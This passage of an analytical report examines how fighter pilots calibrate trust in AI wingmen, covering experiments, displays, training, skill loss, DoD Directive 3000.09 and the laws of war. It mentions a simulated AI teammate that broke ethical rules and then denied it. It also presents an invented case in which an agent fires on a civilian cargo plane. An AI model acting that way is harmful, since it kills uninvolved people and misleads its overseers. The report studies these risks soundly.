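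Five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability, and a study of 17 people could miss a modest effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire to find out what pilots will leave to an agent.

### A pilot who makes the agent slightly worse

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and 80 are right. The pilot accepts 70 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, and overrides the rest. Assume that overriding a right decision always leads to a wrong result, and that overriding a wrong decision always corrects it.

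| | Agent right (80) | Agent wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot accepts | 70 successes | 12 failures |
| Pilot overrides | 10 failures | 8 successes |

The team succeeds 70 + 8 = 78 times, while the agent alone would have succeeded 80 times. Yet the pilot looks almost perfectly calibrated, because the pilot accepted 82 decisions and the agent was right 80 times. These totals don't show that the pilot often overrides decisions the agent got right.

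Ten of the pilot's 18 overrides are wrong, meaning they replace a decision that would have worked. The next table compares some ways to improve the score.

| Change | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 70 + 8 = 78 |
| The pilot accepts everything | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| The pilot stops overriding right decisions | 80 + 8 = 88 |
| The pilot overrides every wrong decision | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| The agent improves to 90 right, and the pilot's habits stay the same | 78.75 + 4 = 82.75 |

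Catching every wrong decision helps most, with a gain of 12. Persuading the pilot to trust the agent completely gains only 2. The last row assumes that the agent improves by 10 but the pilot still accepts 87.5% of right decisions and 60% of wrong ones. The team then improves by less than 5, so it can fall further behind the agent alone if the pilot keeps supervising a better agent in the same way.

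The scores count all failures as equally bad. If accepting a wrong decision does more than 1.25 times as much harm as overriding a right one, this pilot makes the team better than the agent alone. In a search of empty desert, the two failures may do about the same harm, but near friendly aircraft, one wrongly accepted attack could do more harm than dozens of needless overrides.

### Five ways to measure trust

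| Measure | What evaluators record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ratings before or after a flight | Pilots who know how the flight ended may rate the agent by the result |
| Continuous rating | A score every minute or so during the mission | Giving the score takes attention, and busy pilots may skip it |
| Overrides | When the pilot rejects an action or switches the agent off | A nervous pilot and a bad agent can produce the same count |
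| Gaze | Where the pilot looks, and for how long | A long look may come from doubt, duty or curiosity |
| Physiology | Heart rate, sweating or pupil size | Combat changes all of these, whatever the agent does |

Overrides have the advantage of measuring reliance directly. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the officer who led operational testing of the F-35 at the time, proposes hours per disengagement as the metric. This adapts the self-driving industry's count of miles driven between human takeovers. Javorsek puts the distance needed to prove a self-driving car as trustworthy as a human at 275 million miles, and asks how many hours the Air Force has.

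The metric doesn't show whether the pilot was right to take over. The pilot in the worked example overrides 18 decisions, close to the ideal 20, but more than half of those overrides do harm. Evaluators therefore need to replay each override in a simulator, as engineers can before using an override to train an agent.

Gaze is an attractive measure of trust because a camera can record it without interrupting anyone. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (2024), Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues used data from 22 people, including drone operators and novices, who directed simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. They trained models to tell high from low trust ratings using the 30 seconds of eye movements before each rating. The best model was right 76% of the time.

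The model's overall accuracy of 76% is no better than a program would achieve by ignoring the eye movements and always choosing "low". The model identified every case of low trust, and 76% of the cases it labelled low really were low. Together, these figures imply that it labelled practically every case low. The models also needed training data from each person, and one meant to work across people performed poorly.

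The meaning of a look also depends on what the person is looking at. Gibbs and colleagues expected trusting people to look longer at important parts of the screen. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, instead treated long looks at a task the automation was already doing as a sign of mistrust. Both interpretations are reasonable for their own displays, but an evaluator has to test a rule again before using it in a different cockpit.

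Physiological measures are less direct evidence of trust. Ranes and colleagues left them out of their analysis because they reflect arousal, and so stress, more directly than trust. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) investigated how factors such as the distance between two aircraft affect a pilot's workload while an autonomous pilot flies. If flying close to an opponent raises workload, a faster heartbeat at that moment is poor evidence that the pilot distrusts the agent.

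### Two experiments in fighter simulators

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the job of a CCA flight lead. Its 28 participants sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four CCA on missions against enemy air defences. Half had flown military aircraft, for about 1,600 hours on average, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

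Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. In each mission they had to decide whether each of five radar tracks was a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores accurate and others misleading. Participants could check each drone's data for themselves, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

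The tablet also showed the Continuous Online Numerical Score, a trust rating from 1 to 5. Participants could change it at any time, and it blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds. The analysis gave more weight to ratings made soon after feedback. The average rating was 3.82 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad ones, so trust changed in the right direction, which is the minimum requirement for calibration. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly when most recommendations were good.

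Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust for the rest of a mission, but their evidence is weak. According to their results, the mission that began badly had three bad recommendations followed by two good ones, and the mission that began well had three good ones followed by two bad ones. Trust could therefore have depended on how many recommendations were good rather than on which came first. Missions with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations in different orders would separate the two explanations. The paper's method and results sections also give different schedules for two of the missions.

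The continuous trust rating had no significant relationship with performance, although the paper's discussion suggests that it did. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission correlated with correct identification (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48). But participants had already received feedback on their decisions before they answered the questionnaire, so success may have raised their trust instead of trust leading to success.

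The attempt to measure trust through heart rate mostly failed. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristband, and the experimenters collected the data only from pilots. Around the moments when pilots received feedback, heart rate differed by only about a fourteenth of its normal variation. Learning of a mistake could cause that difference without any change in trust.

Feedback after every decision also makes trust easier to calibrate than it would be in combat, where a flight lead may never learn that a destroyed radar was a decoy. The lead's trust could then stay high after a run of bad recommendations.

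With several drones, a pilot also has to decide whether one drone's mistake means the others are less reliable too. Laboratory experiments, often with students, had found that one unreliable machine can lower trust in reliable ones nearby. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested this on 13 active and retired fighter pilots. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot went through six scenarios with four CCA, watching for errors, reporting odd behaviour and choosing one aircraft for a strike.

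One of the four CCA was unreliable in four of the scenarios, and all were reliable in the other two. The unreliable CCA increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones. Giving the CCA different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference either.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that others need to repeat the experiment. The task may also have helped the pilots judge each aircraft separately, because they had to look for errors in each one. A lead who glances at the display every two minutes might remember only that one of the drones had gone wrong.

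One drone's mistakes should sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the others, though. If all four drones run the same policy and one chases a decoy because the policy can't recognise it, the pilot should trust all four less in that situation. But if one drone has a broken sensor, its mistakes are little reason to doubt the other three. Pilots can only distinguish these cases if somebody tells them whether the fault was in the aircraft or in the agent.

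### Trust in real flight

Simulators lack the physical danger of flight, which may affect how much people are willing to leave to an agent. The Air Combat Evolution programme, under which agents first flew the X-62A, therefore also funded trust research in aircraft. The company SoarTech led the first phase, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

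Javorsek's briefing describes a way to check a pilot's trust by giving them another job. The pilot acts as mission commander while an agent handles a dogfight, and the pilot's helmet tracks where they look. A pilot who trusts the agent should be able to focus on commanding, while one who doesn't will keep checking the fight.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested real-time measures of trust in flight with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios. They recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it, and how hard they were working. After comparing these measures with conventional trust ratings, the researchers concluded that they could indicate trust in real time. They had not yet worked out how to tell when that trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Evaluation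 pilots may also behave differently from squadron pilots, because their work trains them to look for faults.

The pilot who kept switching off the assistant in an earlier experiment of the programme shows why that last step matters. Switching it off was sensible if the assistant was worse than the pilot, and under-trust if it was better. Which was true can't be determined from the number of disengagements, and the pilot couldn't find out either, because the assistant never ran long enough to succeed or fail. Over-trust tends to produce failures that eventually correct it, but a pilot who never uses an agent may go on under-trusting it indefinitely. A simulator is a good place to correct under-trust, because the pilot can let the agent continue without risking an aircraft.

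According to Military Officer Magazine, DARPA later fitted pilots in trainer jets with heart-rate and sweat sensors to see whether they trusted the agents. To check whether that trust matched the agents' reliability, the researchers would still need a record of how often the agents were right.

The newest of these experiments, Smith and Schnell (2026), *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, went beyond measuring pilots and tested a system meant to help them divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Participants flew in a real aircraft through combat manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to be in control. They also carried out combat tasks other than flying, with and without the system. Smith and Schnell tracked eye movements, head position, workload, performance and trust. With the system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

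Better performance with less work is a valuable result, and it comes from real flight. The rise in trust is harder to judge, because it would be an improvement if participants had been too suspicious but a danger if the system made them comfortable with an unreliable agent. The system may be most useful for directing attention, since a pilot who looks at the right moment can catch a mistake however much they trust the agent.

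*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) suggests that militaries monitor operators as well as AI, and points to cameras that check whether drivers using automation are paying attention. The information would be useful, but pilots who thought it would affect their careers might learn to look at the agent often enough to pass the check.

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights made between 2021 and 2023 in a two-seat light aeroplane that could fly itself. They examined changes in people's trust in the aircraft and in how much trust people needed before relying on it. This threshold helps to explain the gap between trust and reliance, because a pilot's opinion of an agent may stay the same while the pilot demands more of it close to the ground. But the team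 flew the tests to develop the aircraft and only later analysed them for trust, so the records may lack trust ratings from the moments that mattered most.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The best evidence from ordinary fighter squadrons is about a much simpler machine than an AI wingman, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS). The Air Force began installing it in 2014, and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year plan to track how operational pilots' trust in it developed.

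*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 142 F-16 pilots' attitudes to the system, known as Auto-GCAS. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots interviewed during the first year of the field study generally received the system well. Earlier, test pilots had cared about whether it avoided needless pull-ups, whether it recovered the aircraft much as they would have, and whether training had shown them that it worked.

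Military Officer Magazine reports that needless pull-ups at first irritated pilots and led some to disable the system. Engineers improved it, and commanders made pilots use it. The article credited it with saving 11 pilots by late 2023, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved.

These studies are more realistic than a 15-minute simulation because the pilots used the system in their normal work. But surveys and interviews record what pilots believe, and once commanders required them to leave the system on, their reliance on it was no longer a sign of trust. To judge whether the pilots' trust is calibrated, an evaluator needs to know how often the system pulled up for no reason and how often it failed to act, as well as the number of saves.

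Most pilots will never need Auto-GCAS to save them, so much of their trust has to come from other people's experience. Ho and colleagues' interviews therefore covered the system's reputation and stories about it. Such stories are unusually good evidence because the system's job is narrow and the result is obvious. But if an AI wingman chooses a different route and everyone gets home, nobody knows whether the lead's route would have been just as safe. Squadrons could easily form a good or bad opinion of such an agent from a few flights that are only weak evidence of its reliability.

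A safety system that works can also lead people to take more risks. Christianson and colleagues cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car ahead. Evaluators should therefore check whether pilots take more risks after they begin to trust an agent, as well as whether they interrupt it less.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Pilots may misjudge an agent because they can't see what it is doing. In 2025, Vogl and colleagues tested whether more information helps, using 24 US Army aviators and a computer task like the one Ranes and colleagues used. The automation offered to take over tasks in some sessions and took them over without offering first in others. In half of the sessions, a display also showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions.

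The extra information increased the aviators' workload and reduced their awareness of the situation, and did not significantly raise their trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend simple displays by default, with explanations available on request. This is sensible for busy periods, but the same explanations might work better in a debrief, when aviators can read them without doing other tasks.

Vogl and colleagues also concluded that pilots' trust was better calibrated when the automation asked before taking over a task, but their data don't fully support this. Aviators spent less time watching automated tasks when they had chosen to hand them over. However, only one of the four gaze measures differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and trust ratings did not differ significantly. Watching less is an improvement only if the automation is reliable, so the result shows a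 change in monitoring but not necessarily better calibration.

A display is more likely to help if it shows the pilot when to doubt the agent. Taylor summarises a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter on a decision aid for aircraft icing. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator, and half saw how the aid's confidence in its advice changed. Those pilots had fewer stalls caused by ice than the others, who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada showed a cue only when a person's trust seemed miscalibrated, and all four kinds of cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue.

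SoarTech applied these ideas to dogfights in a virtual-reality simulator. According to Taylor, its helmet display showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. It also showed the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds and warned of hard turns. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute. The agent also revised its assessment several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow.

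A confidence figure also needs to be calibrated. When a display gives the agent a 75% chance of winning, the agent should win about 75% of the time. If it wins only half the time, pilots will over-trust the agent by reading the display correctly and believing it. The misleading scores in Scielzo and Lin's experiment created a similar problem.

The worked example shows how to tell whether a display calibrates trust or only raises it. Suppose display A leads the pilot to accept 78 of the agent's 80 right decisions and 18 of its 20 wrong ones. The pilot now accepts 96 decisions instead of 82, but the team succeeds only 80 times, from 78 right decisions accepted and 2 wrong ones rejected. With display B, the pilot accepts 76 right decisions and 6 wrong ones. Acceptance stays at 82, so the pilot's trust may appear unchanged and a designer who measured only trust would choose A, but the team succeeds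 76 + 14 = 90 times with B.

Testing a display this way requires enough wrong decisions. An agent that is wrong once in 100 decisions will rarely make enough of them, so evaluators have to plant errors in a simulator. Five errors are too few, because if a pilot catches four, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of catching errors runs from about 28% to 99%. Pilots who expect planted errors will also look harder than they would on an ordinary flight, so it is better to spread the errors through routine training over several months.

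Designers of tools for air traffic controllers face the same problem. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that an agent's interface must help controllers calibrate their trust in real time, so that they don't have to do all the adapting. For Taylor, this means a good display must sometimes prompt the user to trust the system less. A vendor may be reluctant to build such a display because Air Force pilots' feedback will affect its earnings.

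### Apologies, denials and the return of trust

Calibrated trust should fall after a serious mistake. Researchers who study trust repair look for ways to raise it again, usually by having the machine apologise, deny responsibility or explain itself. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants worked with a simulated AI teammate that violated ethical principles and then apologised or denied it. In group interviews afterwards, they reported trusting it less, and neither response restored their trust. They would still trust it to perform tasks competently, despite their doubts about its ethics.

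Trust may recover with time even when an apology doesn't restore it. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, two people worked with an AI teammate that was secretly played by a researcher's accomplice. It acted ethically or unethically over three missions, and the participants rated their trust after each one. Unethical acts affected nearly all the measures of trust, but by the third mission trust in the AI had returned to its level after the first. Trust in teammates was not significantly related to individual performance.

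Both experiments used simulated teammates on the ground, so they are weak evidence about how a pilot would react to an armed aircraft that attacked the wrong target. They also concern ethical failures, not ordinary flying errors. Trust should return only after somebody has fixed the fault, but an effective apology could restore trust before then.

The pilots Lopez and colleagues interviewed wanted a sign that a machine was improving before they would trust it again. A squadron could give them one by running the corrected agent in a simulator, both in the situation where it failed and in situations the correction did not affect. If pilots then override the agent less often only where it has improved, their trust is following its reliability, but if they override it less often everywhere, the demonstration has probably made them too confident.

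## Preparing pilots for the role and deciding who answers for the agent

A squadron can show its pilots that a corrected agent has improved, but it still has to teach them to lead one, because being a good pilot isn't enough. This training also affects who deserves blame, since it is only fair to hold a pilot responsible for an agent's mistake if the pilot had been trained to recognise the mistake and had a way to stop it.

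### What a flight lead has to learn

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot, a highly automated air defence system, had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews had learned routine drills and uncritical trust in the automation, but not the expertise to question it.

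A course for flight leads should spend much of its time on the agent's failures. For each task, the pilot needs to know which conditions cause the agent to fail, how the failure appears on the display and which order corrects it. Suppose an agent loses sight of an enemy aircraft behind a ridge, finds a different aircraft on the far side and treats the two as one. On the display, the aircraft's symbol may jump a mile sideways or slow by 100 knots. A pilot who has seen this five times in a simulator will probably catch it, while one who has only read about it may mistake it for a display glitch. Each update can change how the agent fails, so pilots need a short refresher afterward.

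Pilots also have to learn which orders the agent can carry out. It can't follow "stay close", for example, unless somebody has defined "close". An instructor can test this skill by asking the pilot to give an order and write down what the agent will do before its plan appears. A pilot who predicts only five plans out of ten is still guessing, even if every mission ends well, while one who predicts nine will notice when the tenth is odd.

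To step in at the right time, a pilot needs to know roughly how long a correction takes. Giving a new order might take five seconds, the agent's read-back two, and the turn ten. In those 17 seconds an aircraft flying at 400 knots covers 1.9 nautical miles, so a lead who waits until the aircraft is a mile from a border will correct it too late. Pilots can memorise such distances for common situations. They also need to practise leaving the agent alone. If instructors reward pilots only for catching faults, pilots will learn to override good decisions, so some simulator missions should contain no faults.

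After landing, the pilot has to describe a problem in a way that lets engineers find it in the recordings. These invented notes describe the same event.

| | A note engineers can't use | A note they can use |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Wingman was sloppy after the first pass" | "At 14:32:10 the agent turned left, towards the second enemy jet" |
| What the pilot expected | (blank) | "A right turn, to stay between me and the first one" |
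| What the pilot did | "Had to sort it out" | "Ordered it back to formation at 14:32:18" |
| Why | (blank) | "It left my tail uncovered. Its distance from the enemy was fine" |
| How sure the pilot is | "It always does this" | "Second time in nine flights. I may have noticed late" |

What the pilot expected is the hardest part to record accurately, because pilots remember their expectations differently once they know how the fight ended. A few words on the cockpit recorder at the time are more useful than a page written later. Pilots should also be careful about suggesting a cause, because a remark such as "Penalise it more for leaving formation" can lead engineers to examine the wrong part of the system.

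### What the services teach and test

The US Air Force has assigned its Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use CCA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’*, the unit began as a detachment in 2023, and its parent wing raised it to squadron level on 5 June 2025. The announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, described a plan to try out ideas in simulation, then fly live experiments to check the results and refine tactics.

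In April 2026 the unit held an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that the unit's own airmen controlled the aircraft, which engineers and test pilots had done before. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) presents this as a move towards having operators lead experiments earlier, which would shape tactics and procedures. No F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight until six months later, so the unit probably learned more about running the aircraft than about leading it from a cockpit.

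In July the unit took the aircraft to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, to practise Agile Combat Employment, in which small teams operate from scattered bases so that one attack can't destroy everything. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) shows an airman from the unit refuelling a YFQ-44A. These exercises and this month's in Florida provide lessons for a future course, but the Air Force has announced neither a standard course for flight leads nor a test they must pass.

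The US Navy has treated work with uncrewed systems more as a separate profession. It created an enlisted specialty in robotics warfare in 2024, and it trains warrant officers to operate the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft, from a control station on the carrier. Specialists get far more practice with the machine than a fighter pilot who also has to keep up other skills. But they don't share the flight lead's view of the fight, so this arrangement suits refuelling better than close teamwork in combat.

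More of these specialties may follow. A Pentagon team is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to start work by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November gave the team until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics.

### Humans and agents in a Swiss simulator

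Pilots could practise with agents long before they have enough real CCA to fly with. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, describe a system that puts people and trained agents into the same simulated air battle. The team came from an AI research institute in Lugano and from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

The agents learn to fly a simulated F-16. The team built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft flies. The agents train through self-play, in tasks that get harder. Each agent has one policy for attacking, one for getting behind an opponent and one for fleeing. A fourth policy, called the commander, chooses among them at each moment. During training the agents can use information about the whole battle, but afterwards each decides for itself.

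The trained agents then move to VR-Forces, a commercial simulator that defence organisations use. A standard network protocol sends them each aircraft's position, orientation and velocity, and they choose their next actions. JSBSim can then calculate how the aircraft responds and send the result to VR-Forces, which keeps the flight physics that the agents learned with. Alternatively, VR-Forces can calculate the response itself, which puts all the aircraft under the same physics but may make the agents' aircraft handle differently than they did in training. People can fly with or against the agents using a joystick in a mock cockpit, and several can take part at once.

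In ten-against-ten battles, the agents won 80% of the time. Their opponents were also simulated and chose among attacking, positioning and fleeing with fixed probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. An opponent that flees a fifth of the time regardless of the situation is fairly easy to beat, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agents would do against skilled people.

Selmonaj and colleagues demonstrate a working connection between humans and agents, but they did not study any pilots and list feedback from real pilots as future work. The paper describes no way for a human to give the agents orders. A pilot could use the system to practise flying beside agents and predicting what they will do, but to practise leading them, the pilot would need a channel for orders and an agent trained to follow them.

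### Agents as coaches

The same technology could coach student pilots. An agent can play an opponent of any skill level, at any hour, and repeat an attack until the student can counter it. This has also been possible in real flight since 2020, when the companies EpiSci and Red 6 had a pilot in a small aircraft dogfight an AI opponent that existed only as an image in the pilot's helmet. The pilot felt real g-forces with no risk of colliding with the opponent.

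An agent can also help find the student's mistake. Chess programs find mistakes by estimating the chance of winning after every move and marking the moves where it falls sharply. If a student's estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 35% during a ten-second turn, the instructor can replay that turn. But the estimate normally assumes that the agent would fly the rest of the fight. A position that is excellent for an agent with perfect timing may be dangerous for a student with 50 hours in the jet, so the program can mark a sensible, cautious turn as a blunder. Engineers would need to base the estimate on fights flown by students of similar ability.

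The evidence that software can coach well comes mostly from outside the cockpit. In the early 2010s, DARPA's Digital Tutor trained new US Navy computer technicians for 16 weeks, after which they solved faults better than technicians with years of experience. Flying has a physical side that this course lacked. In the US Air Force's Pilot Training Next experiment of 2018, students used virtual-reality simulators and software that tracked their performance. Thirteen of the first 20 finished in about six months, roughly half the usual time. But the class was small and many parts of the training changed at once, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed.

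### Losing the practice that makes a flight lead

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes the main danger. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the rare, difficult cases the machine can't handle. People need unusual skill for those cases, but the machine has taken over the routine work they used to practise on. Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants seemed safe partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand. The next generation would not have that experience.

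Flight leads face this second problem more than the first. They still fly their own aircraft, so they should keep their basic handling skills. But every current flight lead first flew as a wingman, and learned from it how much a wingman can see from two miles out, how quickly an order becomes confusing and how it feels to run short of fuel because the lead turned too often. If CCA take the wingman's place, future leads may have to direct work they have hardly done themselves.

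Suppose a squadron flies ten pairs of jets a day, which gives it ten places for human wingmen. It then sends half of its 20 jets out without a human wingman, each leading CCA, and keeps the others in five pairs. It now needs 15 leads a day instead of ten but has only five places in which to train them. If 15 junior pilots each need 100 flights as a wingman, training them all will take 300 flying days instead of 150. The Air Force could avoid this by adding CCA to crewed pairs, though a commander who is short of pilots will be tempted to use CCA to replace the second pilot.

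The best aviation evidence suggests that when pilots rely on automation, their thinking skills suffer more than their handling of the aircraft. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control remained mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A flight lead's job consists largely of this kind of thinking.

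More recent evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain some of the fall, but it is a warning that experienced people can get worse within months.

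Those who are less worried reply that simulators and agents can supply more practice than flying did. A junior pilot might fly as a wingman three times a week, but could fly ten simulated missions in the same time, with an emergency in every one. There is good evidence that simulators help. Robert Hays and colleagues (1992) combined earlier experiments and found that jet pilots trained with both simulators and aircraft nearly always did better than those trained in aircraft alone. Brian Schreiber and Winston Bennett (2006) followed F-16 teams through a week of linked simulator missions. The teams lost about half as many aircraft at the end as at the beginning.

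But the first result supports using simulators in addition to flying, not in place of it, and the second measured improvement in the same simulator the teams had trained in. Bainbridge also objected to this reply, arguing that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

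CCA may also give pilots less live practice than they expect. When the Air Force chose a base for its first CCA unit in 2025, it said the aircraft would not need many daily flights to stay ready, because they are semi-autonomous. Flying less saves a lot of money, and the agents don't need the daily flights, but the pilots who lead them still need the practice.

The sensible response is to protect the wingman stage. A squadron could require a minimum number of live flights as a human wingman before anyone leads CCA, and use agents in the simulator to add variety. It should then test leads flying without any CCA, in case jamming or losses leave them alone. The US Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would order a study of how AI affects essential warfighting skills (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The study would be most useful if it measured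 pilots' skills before most squadrons receive CCA.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy makes training part of the case for allowing a weapon. The main text, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment, and must review the training periodically so that people understand what the system can and can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it.

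The directive divides weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human to approve every shot.

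A flight lead's wording can therefore put the same CCA in different categories. "Attack those two aircraft" names a specific group, so the system is semi-autonomous, even if the agent chooses when to fire. "Attack any enemy fighter in this area" leaves the selection to the agent, because under the directive a type of aircraft doesn't count as a specific group. If the Air Force intended CCA to work the second way, senior officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent case.

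The directive makes an exception for a supervised system that defends a crewed aircraft against sudden attacks, as long as it fires at objects rather than people. The exception seems to cover a CCA that shoots down missiles aimed at its flight lead, but probably not one that shoots at the crewed fighter that launched them. The Air Force's statement that only a human can decide to release a weapon from a CCA is stricter than the directive.

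On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons to include software that selects targets for other weapons, because the decision to strike may be made in that software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues instead for tightening the existing categories, which people often confuse.

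Congress may put some of these requirements into law. The Senate committee's draft, which Liang describes, keeps the phrase about human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would require ways to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for AI that recommends attacks. These would be useful because an agent can shape a pilot's decision without making it. Liang was uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law.

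### What the law of armed conflict requires

International law has no special rules for AI wingmen, so the ordinary rules apply. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. These rules are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

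These duties fall on people and states, so no one can transfer them to an agent. A pilot who orders an attack still has to judge whether it is lawful, and can't do so properly unless the agent is predictable enough.

An attack can be unlawful without being a war crime, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A pilot who honestly but wrongly believes that a target is military doesn't commit a war crime by attacking it. The state can still owe compensation for an unlawful attack, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This is reasonable as criminal law, but it means that after a serious mistake by an agent, victims may have a claim against a government even though nobody can be prosecuted.

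### A fault that a pilot had reported

This case is invented. In March a pilot named Ames sees an agent lose an opponent behind a ridge and resume its attack on a different aircraft. Ames reports this. The vendor's engineers reproduce the fault in 3 of 1,000 simulated attacks near high ground and schedule a fix for June. In April a test team approves a smaller update after running its standard tests, none of which involves a ridge. The squadron commander has read the report but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

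In May, during a war, a pilot named Brandt selects an enemy aircraft and orders the agent to attack it. The agent loses the target behind a mountain, picks up a civilian cargo plane and fires 15 seconds later. The cargo plane's two crew members die.

Brandt is responsible for choosing the target and for watching the attack as closely as the situation allowed. If nobody had passed on Ames's report and the display showed nothing unusual, Brandt did the job properly. If Brandt knew about the fault and ordered an attack across mountains anyway, or saw the symbol jump and did nothing for 15 seconds, Brandt deserves a share of the blame. The pilots who told researchers they would feel like parents to an agent might feel guilty in either case, but their guilt wouldn't make them responsible.

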